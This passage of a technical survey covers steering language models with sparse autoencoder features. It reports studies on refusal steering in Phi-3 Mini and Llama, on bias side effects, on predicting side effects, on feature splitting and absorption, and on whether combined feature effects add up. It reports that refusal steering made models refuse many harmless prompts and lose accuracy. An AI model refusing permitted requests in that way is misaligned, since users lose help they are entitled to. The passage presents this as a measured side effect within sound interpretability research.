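One safety use for steering is to make a model refuse harmful requests. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers, from Microsoft and the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, began with a single refused request, for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers turned these up and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful prompts.

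The table shows the results, in percent, of fixing this feature at 10 and at 12 on every token. The prompts come from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests mathematics.

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
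| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

Steering made the model refuse far more harmful requests than the written instruction did, but it also made the model refuse many harmless ones and do worse on questions unrelated to safety. Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by about five points and halved the mathematics score.

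O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on these benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, the steered model chose answer C far more often than any other. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered the mathematics score from 79% to 61%.

To test whether refusal itself lowered accuracy, O'Brien and colleagues amplified an unrelated feature that makes Phi-3 Mini talk about philosophy. Accuracy sometimes fell even further than with the refusal feature, and the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Safety and ability therefore needn't conflict. The damage more likely comes from holding a feature at a high value on every token, although a comparison with random directions of the same size would have tested this more directly. O'Brien and colleagues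 suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt, which would leave most harmless requests unsteered.

Side effects can also occur at strengths that leave general accuracy mostly intact. When Anthropic increased a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, within this range, the model's measured gender bias rose by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while one about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature fires don't reliably predict its effects. Two features for neutrality and balance, however, tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test.

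### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every feature at many strengths takes a lot of computing. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether cheap statistics could identify the troublesome features in advance. Duan took 300 features from each of four models, added each feature's decoder direction once at the last token of a text, and measured two things:

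- **Stability** is the average cosine similarity between the change in the logits in each context and the average change over all contexts.
- **Collateral spread** is the number of features in a later layer whose activation moves by more than a set amount.

The predictors describe a feature's encoder and decoder directions, how often it fires, which features fire with it, and how strongly its decoder direction directly affects the logits. Duan fitted a linear model on some features and used it to predict the values for the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values when activation strength is left out of the predictors. The last column gives the best single statistic that Duan reports for either measure.

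| Model | Stability | Collateral spread | Best single statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Similarity to neighbouring decoder directions |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Size of the direct effect on the logits |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder direction |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Size of the direct effect on the logits |

These predictions were clearly better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature fires. In every model but Gemma, they still predicted stability after Duan controlled for the size of the steering effect. But no single statistic was best everywhere, so researchers would have to refit the predictor for each model and dictionary.

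Duan then used the predictions to choose one group of features that should steer cleanly and another that shouldn't, with 25 to 32 features in each, and tested both on new text. In GPT-2 Small, the features predicted to be clean were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and disturbed fewer other features for the same size of effect. In Pythia 70M, they were more stable (0.88 against 0.80) but didn't disturb significantly fewer features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they disturbed about a quarter fewer features but were no more stable. In Gemma 2 2B, the only significant gain was that they disturbed 4% fewer features.

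Even the features predicted to be clean were inconsistent in the larger models, with an average stability of 0.22 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* sets its cut-off for a single direction at a similarity of 0.80 between pairs of effects, which corresponds to a stability of roughly $\sqrt{0.80}$, or 0.89. Screening can find the better features in a dictionary, but those may still steer differently across contexts.

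The results may also not carry over to the strengths people use in practice. Duan added each decoder direction with a coefficient of 1. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of 772 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 35 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, though at different layers from Duan's. Relative to these activations, a direction of length 1 would be a very small push in Gemma and a larger one in Llama, which might partly explain why prediction worked worse in Gemma. In GPT-2 Small, Duan also tried half and double the strength. The features predicted to be clean remained more stable at all three strengths, but their advantage in collateral spread weakened at double strength.

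## What do splitting and absorption do to an intervention?

Some of the inconsistency in steering could come from the dictionary rather than the model. Splitting and absorption change which inputs a feature fires on and what its decoder direction contains, so changing one feature can affect two texts differently even if both contain the same concept. The two worked examples below are derivations, not experiments. They use idealised features like those in the toy models and restore the reconstruction error as usual.

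### An absorbed pair

Let the orthogonal unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions of a parent concept and its child. The parent feature's decoder direction is $p$, and the child feature's is $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. On text with only the parent concept, the activation is $p$ and the parent feature fires at 1. On text with the child concept, the activation is $p+c$, the child feature fires at about 1.41, and the parent feature does not fire. The table shows the activation after each intervention.

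| Intervention | Text with only the parent | Text with the child |
|---|---|---|
| None | $p$ | $p + c$ |
| Ablate the parent feature | 0 | $p + c$ |
| Ablate the child feature | $p$ | 0 |
| Fix the parent feature at 4 | $4p$ | $5p + c$ |
| Fix the child feature at 4 | $3.8p + 2.8c$ | $2.8p + 2.8c$ |

Ablating the parent feature does nothing on text that contains the child concept, because the parent feature isn't active there. Ablating the child feature removes both concepts. To remove only the child concept, a researcher would have to set the child feature to 0 and the parent feature to 1, which requires knowing about the absorption.

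Turning features up causes less trouble. The parent feature's decoder direction is still correct, so turning it up adds the parent concept to any text, although fixing it at 4 leaves slightly more of that concept on text with the child than on other text. On text with neither concept, fixing the child feature at 4 adds about 2.8 of each concept. The added parent concept may do little harm, since the child implies it.

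A researcher can also remove the parent whether or not its feature fires, by subtracting $(x \cdot p)\,p$ from the activation $x$. This leaves 0 on text with only the parent and $c$ on text with the child. In a real model, it would also remove part of any other concept whose direction overlaps with $p$.

A child feature usually carries less of the parent than the equal shares in this example suggest. The example's child feature has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the parent, while the similarity between the "short" feature and the probe for S is only 0.12. Turning up the "short" feature would therefore add much less of the first letter per unit of strength.

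### One sibling out of several

Splitting causes a different problem, because the dictionary may have no general feature to increase. Suppose it has only the two combined pet features, with decoder directions (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. Fixing the cat feature at 4 on unrelated text adds about 2.8 along each of the "pet" and "cat" directions, so a researcher who wanted the model to write about pets would probably get text about cats.

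Fixing both features at 2 adds the same 2.8 of "pet" but only 1.4 each of "cat" and "dog". In general, let $g$ be the shared direction and $s_i$ the part specific to sibling $i$, all at right angles. Dividing a total strength $a$ equally among $n$ siblings adds

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}\,g + \frac{a}{n\sqrt{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

Adding more siblings at the same total strength shrinks each specific part but leaves the shared part the same size. With ten kinds of pet and a total strength of 4, the intervention would add 2.8 of "pet" and about 0.28 of each animal.

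Ablating only one sibling leaves the others in place, so without the cat feature, the dictionary still represents pets in every text about dogs. If siblings overlap, as features for neighbouring ranges of dates might, part of the concept also remains on inputs that activate both the ablated feature and another sibling.

### Adding the neighbours

If this arithmetic carries over to language models, steering with several siblings should work better than steering with one. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested a related idea on methods that already combine 100 features or more. These methods compare activations on examples of wanted and unwanted output, score each feature by how much it differs between them, and steer with the $k$ highest-scoring features. The researchers tried four scoring rules on three tasks:

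- **Knowledge conflicts:** the model should answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training.
- **Sentiment:** the model should continue movie reviews more positively.
- **Detoxification:** the model should avoid toxic text when a prompt tends to provoke it.

Performance rose quickly as $k$ increased from 100, then levelled off or fell. The researchers replaced the lower half of the top 100 with random features ranked between 50 and 150, and some of the 32 resulting sets beat the original. This is weak evidence against the ranking, because a few of 32 sets could beat even a well-chosen one by luck.

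Their alternative works down the ranking, adding each feature together with its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity from among the top $2k$, until it has $k$ features in total. It weakens each neighbour according to its similarity to the features already chosen from the ranking. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four scoring rules.

| Model | Task | No steering | Top-scoring features | With neighbours |
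|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 69.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Sentiment | 38.2 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Detoxification | 62.8 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sentiment | 38.5 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Detoxification | 62.5 | 72.9 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Knowledge conflicts | – | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Sentiment | – | 61.0 | 62.5 |
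| Gemma 3 12B | Detoxification | – | 72.7 | 73.1 |

On the two smaller models, neighbours raised success in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring rule, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Of these gains, 17 were significant at the lenient 10% level. They were small compared with the 9 to 31 points already gained by steering with the top-scoring features. The largest, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for detoxification on Llama 2 with the rule based on average activation. This result should be treated with some caution, because with larger values of $k$ the same combination produced meaningless text that still counted as non-toxic.

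Similarity seems to matter. In a separate test of detoxification on Gemma 2 2B, neighbours did about 3.5 points better than random features from the same pool. But Liu and colleagues inferred splitting from similar decoder directions and didn't measure it. Some of the neighbours they list look like products of splitting, such as "profanity and strong negative emotions" for a feature about anger, with a similarity of 0.20. Others don't, such as a feature for punctuation marks that had a similarity of 0.44 with one for medical test results. Adding similar directions also produces a longer steering vector, so the neighbours may help partly by making the intervention stronger. Comparing the two methods with steering vectors of equal length would test this.

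Selecting features by high scores can also yield poor ones for reasons unrelated to splitting. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares each feature's steering effect with a coefficient that measures the feature's association with the model's answer. For the features with the largest coefficients, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the steering effect. These coefficients had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. An attribution score, which estimates a feature's effect on the answer, had the right sign for at least 379 of 380 feature-task pairs when the researchers steered more strongly. Using a better score might therefore reveal useful features that would be missed using an association score, whether or not they are split siblings.

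### Do crowded features steer more easily?

Splitting should produce clusters of features with similar decoder directions. Khan and colleagues measured the density around each of their refusal features as the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. In Gemma and Llama, features in denser neighbourhoods needed less strength to raise the refusal rate by 10 points. The table gives the rank correlation between density and the strength needed, for features that achieved this increase.

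| Model and layer | Dictionary width | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 88 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | 89 | −0.435 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 73 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 73 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 54 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 300 | −0.220 |
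| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | 98 | about 0 |

Similarity to the single nearest neighbour gave comparable results, with a correlation of up to −0.490 in Gemma and −0.266 in Llama. These measures help rank features but are little use for choosing a strength, because a regression on them explained almost none of the variation. In Qwen, crowding was related only to whether a feature reached the threshold, and in the opposite direction, with the features that failed to reach it tending to be in denser neighbourhoods.

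Khan and colleagues suggest that when a crowded feature is steered, its neighbours add to the effect. In one set, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. However, the dictionary isn't part of the model, so neighbouring features can't amplify the intervention. They may only indicate a direction to which the model already responds. A feature surrounded by refusal features probably points towards refusal too, which could be enough to explain why it needs less steering strength.

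The study doesn't show that splitting causes the relation, and one of its comparisons is evidence against a simple version of that idea. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, average density rose from 0.194 in the narrower dictionary to 0.323 in the wider one, but the average strength needed was 3.39 in both, and about the same share of features never reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues conclude that what matters is how crowded a feature is relative to others in its dictionary. Crowding can have causes other than splitting, such as an L0 so low that features mix the same concepts.

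Steering more crowded features may also have more side effects. In GPT-2 Small, Duan found a rank correlation of 0.466 between how crowded a feature's decoder direction was and how many later features changed when the feature was steered. In Pythia 70M, more crowded features had less consistent effects, with a correlation of −0.360. Splitting could inflate the count of changed features, though, because a single change to a concept may count as ten if the later dictionary divides that concept among ten features.

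### Concepts that survive removal

When ablating a feature doesn't remove a concept, researchers often suspect splitting, but few have tested whether the other split features preserve the concept. *Many Are My Names* reports a preliminary check on Gemma 3 4B in which ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The paper gives no numbers for this check, which doesn't show whether splitting was the reason. The paper uses steering instead, which is less specific than ablation. Between 40% and 72% of random directions, depending on the layer, also passed its test for a consistent effect, although most of those effects were hard to classify.

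A concept can be spread over many features. In an ordinary dictionary for the language model Mistral 7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies 77 features that respond to month names. The 12 that contribute most to representing months supply only 28% of the 77 features' activation on those names, so ablating them would leave most of that activation in place.

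The paper's own autoencoder uses groups of directions instead of single ones. When the researchers removed the part of the activation within the main group for months, the probability that the model would name a month next fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, so the model could still often name a month without that group. Removing other groups or random directions left the probability at 84.7% or higher. The experiment doesn't show how much the grouping helped, because it has no matching test that removes a single ordinary feature.

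The autoencoder's training method also affects how widely information is spread across features. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with a standard autoencoder, removing the 50 features most important to a probe that recognises actions lowered the probe's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%. With an autoencoder trained to keep the same features active across consecutive frames, removing just 10 lowered it from 20.2% to 10.9%. The probe's input is the autoencoder's features, so these results don't show how removing them would affect the video model itself.

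The closest examples of incomplete removal come from image generators. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes suppressing features to stop a model from drawing particular things. "Parachute" involved more features, and more scattered ones, than "nudity" or "Van Gogh", and was removed less completely. We would expect this from splitting, but the paper's explanation is only that the concept seems to divide less cleanly into features.

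With the same method, suppressing nudity sometimes removed the whole person from the picture. Absorption could be the cause, because nudity implies a person and ablating an absorbing child feature also removes its parent, but nobody tested for it. The researchers suggest that the model leaves people out when it has no replacement for the suppressed concept. Milder suppression reduced the problem. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) raises the related concern that suppressing a feature to remove one concept can damage other concepts that share it.

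Researchers have to look beyond the features they removed to find out whether other features still carry a concept. *ESSI* (2026), also about image models, uses a probe on the model's own activations. The probe can detect the concept even when features outside the removed set carry it. The paper also checks the generated images, because later parts of the model or the text prompt can restore the concept.

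Removing features sometimes leaves little of a concept behind. After SHIFT, the profession classifier's predictions matched the person's gender only slightly more often than chance. The automated version of this test is less informative about what remains because, as *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it, it measures only how well a classifier predicts profession after the ablation. A poor result could mean that sibling features still carry gender information or that the ablation damaged information about professions.

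### Does absorption explain failed steering?

Direct evidence shows that absorption matters for ablation. On every word that Chanin and colleagues counted as absorbed, the letter's main features were inactive, so ablating them would have done nothing. The model's answer about the word's first letter depended most on another feature. These results cover first letters and don't show how often absorption interferes with removing other concepts.

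Direct evidence is missing for turning features up, because none of these studies measured absorption in a set of features and then tested whether the affected ones steered worse. Wang and colleagues compared label scores with steering across 90 autoencoders, and repeating that comparison with absorption scores would be a good start. It would have to account for width and sparsity, which affect both splitting and absorption.

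The worked example suggests that any such link may be weak for parent features, because absorption leaves their decoder directions intact. Absorption is therefore a poor explanation for AxBench's low scores, which came from turning features up. Hedging and splitting are more plausible causes, since they can make a feature's decoder direction mixed or too narrow. Absorption should cause more trouble when an intervention depends on a feature firing, such as when a system steers the model towards refusal only if a general "harmful request" feature is active.

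## Do features that make sense alone make sense together?

Many of the interventions that worked best changed several features at once. SHIFT removed 55, and CorrSteer amplified one feature in every layer. Anyone who plans such an intervention from what each feature does alone assumes that the effects add up. The decoder is linear, so they do add up in the activation, but the later layers aren't linear, so the effects on the model's behaviour may not.

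### Why effects can fail to add up

Turning up feature 1 by $\alpha_1$ and feature 2 by $\alpha_2$ moves the activation by exactly $\alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2$, but their effects on later layers may not add up in the same way. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If its input starts at 0 and each feature adds 0.8, either feature alone has no effect, but the two together produce an output of 0.6. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum, for example when either feature alone is enough to determine the model's answer.

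For a smooth measure $m$ of the output, the interaction between the two features is approximately

$$m(x+\alpha_1 d_1+\alpha_2 d_2) - m(x+\alpha_1 d_1) - m(x+\alpha_2 d_2) + m(x) \approx \alpha_1\alpha_2\, d_1^\top H d_2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. Halving both strengths roughly halves each feature's own effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter. Gentle interventions should therefore combine more predictably than strong ones.

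### Measuring what single effects leave out

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured the size of these interactions. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token. They kept some of these features, removed the others, left the rest of the activation unchanged (including the reconstruction error), and let the model continue. The response $g(S)$ is a number computed from the model's output when they keep the set $S$, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb.

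Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. The researchers sampled 384, giving each feature an even chance of staying. On 256 of these they fitted a model with a constant and one effect per feature,

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i,$$

and they tested its predictions on the other 128. The share of the variation that the best such model leaves unexplained is the first-order SAE additivity residual, or SAR1:

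$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(S)\big)}.$$

SAR1 is 0 if the effects add perfectly. SAR2 is the same quantity for a model that also has a term for every pair of features.

Two features might produce a response of 0 when the model keeps neither, 1 when it keeps either one alone, and 3 when it keeps both.

| Features kept | Response | Best sum of single effects | Error |
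|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The average squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the responses is 1.1875, so SAR1 is about 0.05. Ma and colleagues prove that, with even chances, the average squared error is a sum over all groups of two or more features, where each group of $n$ features contributes the square of its average interaction, divided by $4^n$. Here that gives $1^2/4^2 = 0.0625$, which matches the error above.

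Two features can interact substantially even when SAR1 is small. In this example, the single effects explain 95% of the variation, yet the two features together have an effect 50% larger than the sum of their separate effects. SAR1 also describes the best possible sum of single effects, which a researcher can find only by testing many combinations. A researcher who started with both features active and ablated them one at a time would measure an effect of 2 for each and predict a response of −1 with both removed. That prediction leaves 21% of the variation unexplained.

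The main experiments tested six behaviours in one layer each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and Tom, and comparing numbers. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median SAR1 ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so on a typical prompt a sum of single effects explained more than 90% of the variation.

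The remaining interactions were mostly between pairs. Adding pair terms raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured responses from 0.978 to 0.996, with an improvement in all 18 settings. Because the 120 extra coefficients might help by themselves, the researchers also tried 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms, which did worse than the pair terms in every setting. Pair terms also help slightly in choosing the subset with the highest response. Subsets chosen using single effects alone fell short of the highest response by 2.7% of the available range on average, compared with 0.5% when pairs were included.

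Good reconstruction didn't guarantee that the effects of removing features add up. Ma and colleagues compared six dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 3 1B and checked how often the single-effects model wrongly predicted whether removing features would raise or lower the response. These mistakes were almost unrelated to reconstruction error, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. Their correlation with SAR1 was 0.27 to 0.43, though we would expect some relation because both come from the same fitted model.

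### Learned features and rotated ones

Effects might add up simply because the later layers respond almost linearly to changes of this size. Any way of dividing the activation into 16 pieces would then do as well as the learned features. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them. If the columns of $D$ are the original contributions, the mixtures are the columns of

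$$D' = DQ, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad Q\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}.$$

The first condition makes $Q$ a rotation (or a reflection), so the mixtures span the same space. The second keeps their total the same. The table gives the median SAR1 in six of the 18 settings.

| Model | Behaviour | Learned features | Rotated mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Pronouns | 0.0243 | 0.1411 |
| Mistral 7B | Verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 |
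| Llama 3.1 8B | Comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Copying | 0.0410 | 0.0833 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Naming the recipient | 0.0213 | 0.0240 |
| Mistral 7B | Comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 |

The learned features had the lower residual in all 18 settings, although the two are nearly tied in the last row. Larger disturbances can't explain the gap, because the rotation leaves the average and covariance of the altered activations unchanged.

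Uneven contributions might explain some of it. If one feature produces most of the response, that feature is either present or absent, and a sum of single effects fits the response perfectly however nonlinear the later layers are. A rotation spreads the feature over several pieces, so the nonlinearity produces interactions between them. For example, if the response is the square of the amount that remains, keeping or removing the whole contribution gives 1 or 0, and SAR1 is 0. If the same contribution is split into two halves that are kept or removed separately, the responses are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and SAR1 is 0.11.

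So the result is good evidence that the learned features divide the activation usefully, since one thing people want from a dictionary is for it to concentrate a response in few features. It is weaker evidence that the features match concepts. Random mixtures are also an easy baseline to beat. A harder comparison would be dictionaries whose decoder directions had to stay near random starting values, which came close to trained ones on several benchmarks.

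### Removing features and adding directions

Steering usually adds directions to an activation instead of removing contributions from it. Ma and colleagues tested addition with 16 directions that CorrSteer had selected for Llama 3.1 8B, at their published strengths. They sampled 1,024 combinations and measured Llama's accuracy with each on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. They used half of the combinations to fit the models and the other half to test them.

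| Model of the combined effect | Variation left unexplained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Individual effects explained more than 90% of the variation when the researchers removed features, but just over a third when they added directions. There are several likely reasons for this difference.

One difference is that the removed features had all fired together on the same prompt, so removing any subset of them produces an activation somewhere between the original and one without the 16 contributions. Added directions may never occur together in ordinary text, so the later layers may receive combinations that training didn't prepare them for. The size of the change also matters. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, SAR1 fell in eight of nine settings. But CorrSteer's strengths are within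 the range that features normally reach, so excessive strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Position in the model probably matters too. The removals took place in one layer, whereas the 16 added directions were each in a different layer, from 12 to 30. The effect of each addition passes through the layers that follow and changes the activations to which the next direction is added. Removals at an early layer also combined less predictably, because more computation follows. For copying in Mistral, SAR1 was 0.18 at layer 8 and 0.02 at layer 24. The rotated mixtures showed a similar decline in most comparisons, so much of the decline must come from the model rather than the features.

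Finally, the removal experiment measured a logit difference, which changes smoothly, while the steering experiment measured accuracy, which changes only when a different option scores highest. Two directions that are each too weak to change an answer may change it together, and this counts as an interaction even if their effects on the logits add up exactly. Because the steering experiment differed from the removals in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Measuring logits with the same 16 directions would separate the effect of the metric from the other differences.

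The figures for steering are also rough. When Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with 384 combinations instead of 1,024, single effects left 0.78 unexplained. The figure in these smaller runs was only 0.26 for six directions and 0.50 for eight, which suggests that combinations of fewer directions are more predictable. Results also varied by subject, from 0.22 in engineering to 0.92 in chemistry, with 100 questions in each. In five of the 14 subjects, adding pairs made predictions on new combinations worse. Anyone steering with a dozen directions would do better to test the combination itself than to add up single effects.

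### Effects on other concepts

Even when the effects of features add up, they may change the wrong concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They controlled how often any two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several types of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B for these sentences, and compared them with public dictionaries.

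Most features responded to no more than one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe kept helping substantially until it had at least ten. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting. Their method of generating sentences may also contribute, because the grammar expresses each concept through a limited set of words, and a feature for one of those words captures only part of the concept. The best methods recognized concepts nearly as well when two concepts had a correlation of up to 0.5. At higher correlations, most methods got worse, including supervised probes.

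On this evidence, steering one concept should leave the others alone. To find out, the researchers picked the feature with the strongest estimated effect on each concept value and fixed it at five times its highest activation. Probes on the final layer then measured how every concept changed. Two scores summarise the results. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own concept with its effects on the others:

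$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target}|}{\sum |\text{changes in values of other concepts}|}.$$

Independence compares a concept's response to its own feature with its response to features for other concepts. The table gives the averages for autoencoders trained with a correlation of 0.1. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from contrasts between texts.

| Autoencoder | Pythia 70M, independence | Pythia 70M, selectivity | Gemma 2 2B, independence | Gemma 2 2B, selectivity |
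|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Sparse shift | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Together, the side effects were typically three or four times as large as the intended effect. This sum covers several values, so the average side effect was much smaller. If there were eight values, a selectivity of 0.30 would mean that the average side effect was about 0.4 times the intended effect, which is still large for features that had each seemed to represent one concept. Some features had much higher selectivity, up to 1.21 in Gemma.

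In this experiment, most of these side effects seem to have a cause other than hedging, which could produce them by mixing correlated concepts into one direction. The side effects were already widespread when the correlation between two concepts was 0.1, and raising it to 0.9 barely changed the overall pattern. The later layers may link the concepts, or the probes may be inaccurate on activations that steering has pushed far outside their usual range.

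Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined change in a concept's log odds almost perfectly. The share of variation explained was 1.00 in 19 of 24 comparisons and never below 0.93. So although steering one feature changed several concepts, those effects changed little when a second feature was steered too. Unlike the MMLU-Pro experiment, this one used two directions in the same layer and a continuous measure.

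The researchers conclude that the features act on separate subspaces, a property they call disjointness. Additivity doesn't establish this, because even overlapping directions have effects that add up if the later layers respond linearly. But in a setting like this, a researcher who has measured the side effects of each feature in a pair can use additivity to estimate the side effects of both together.

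### Two vectors whose sum does something else

Adding two steering vectors doesn't always combine their effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (November 2026) found two vectors that each steer a language model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task. In a second experiment, one vector steered the model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on the vector's length.

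Hewitt designed these experiments to test two claims of the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts combine by addition and that length along a direction shows how strong a concept is. Neither result would be possible if both claims held for every direction.

The results are less mysterious given that gradient descent adjusted the vectors until they had the required effects. Adding $v_1$, $v_2$ or $v_1+v_2$ to an activation gives three different points, and a nonlinear network's behaviour at the third need not follow from its behaviour at the other two. In a model with 2,304 entries per activation, the two vectors give the optimiser 4,608 numbers to adjust, and it has to produce the right behaviour at only three points.

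Autoencoder training rewards directions that reconstruct ordinary activations, so an unrelated behaviour at the sum of two of them would be an accident. The experiments therefore don't show how often the sum of two features does something unexpected, and the evidence from Mueller and colleagues suggests that large surprises are uncommon for pairs. The experiments do show that two features don't have to combine sensibly just because their directions add, which people often assume without saying so. Two interventions that each pass a safety test could fail it together, so the combination needs its own test.

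Hewitt anticipates the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural, and replies that there is no reason to consider an autoencoder's directions more natural, especially since vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Hewitt adds that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define it formally. The comparison with rotated mixtures is a partial answer, because it shows that some ways of dividing an activation give parts that combine more predictably than others, and that the learned features are among the better ones. But the comparison concerns removing contributions that are already present, and nobody has shown the same for adding decoder directions at the strengths used for steering.

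Steering with a feature can also produce different behaviours at different lengths when nobody optimised the feature to do this. The Qwen3 disclaimer feature is an example, though it is less clear-cut than a vector with four working settings.

### One feature or all of them

If features combine imperfectly, adding more of them may make an intervention worse. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* found this in Gemma 2 9B. The task was again to resolve knowledge conflicts in favour of the passage. An existing method ranks features by their correlation with the wanted behaviour and amplifies all those above a cut-off, often more than 50 in a single layer. The researchers steered with each of these features separately on 200 examples. In layers 30 and 31, some single features corrected more answers than the whole set did. The most effective feature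 in layer 30 ranked fairly low by correlation.

The researchers attribute this to redundant features that interfere with the good ones. A simpler explanation is possible, because adding many features in one layer is the same as adding one vector, the weighted sum of their directions. A single feature and the full set are then two vectors that differ in direction and length, and the researchers tuned strengths for their own interventions, noting that a few features need a higher strength. The best of more than 50 features tested on 200 examples will also look somewhat better than it is.

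Their own method chooses features by how they affect each other. It amplifies each candidate feature and records the five features, in the same layer or later ones, whose activations rise most. Features that many others activate count as key features. The method then steers with the key features in the layer where they work best and in the layers before it. This left eight features for Gemma 2 9B. The table gives, for two datasets, the percentage of answers that followed the passage.

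| Model | NQ-Swap, full set | NQ-Swap, key features | Macnoise, full set | Macnoise, key features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

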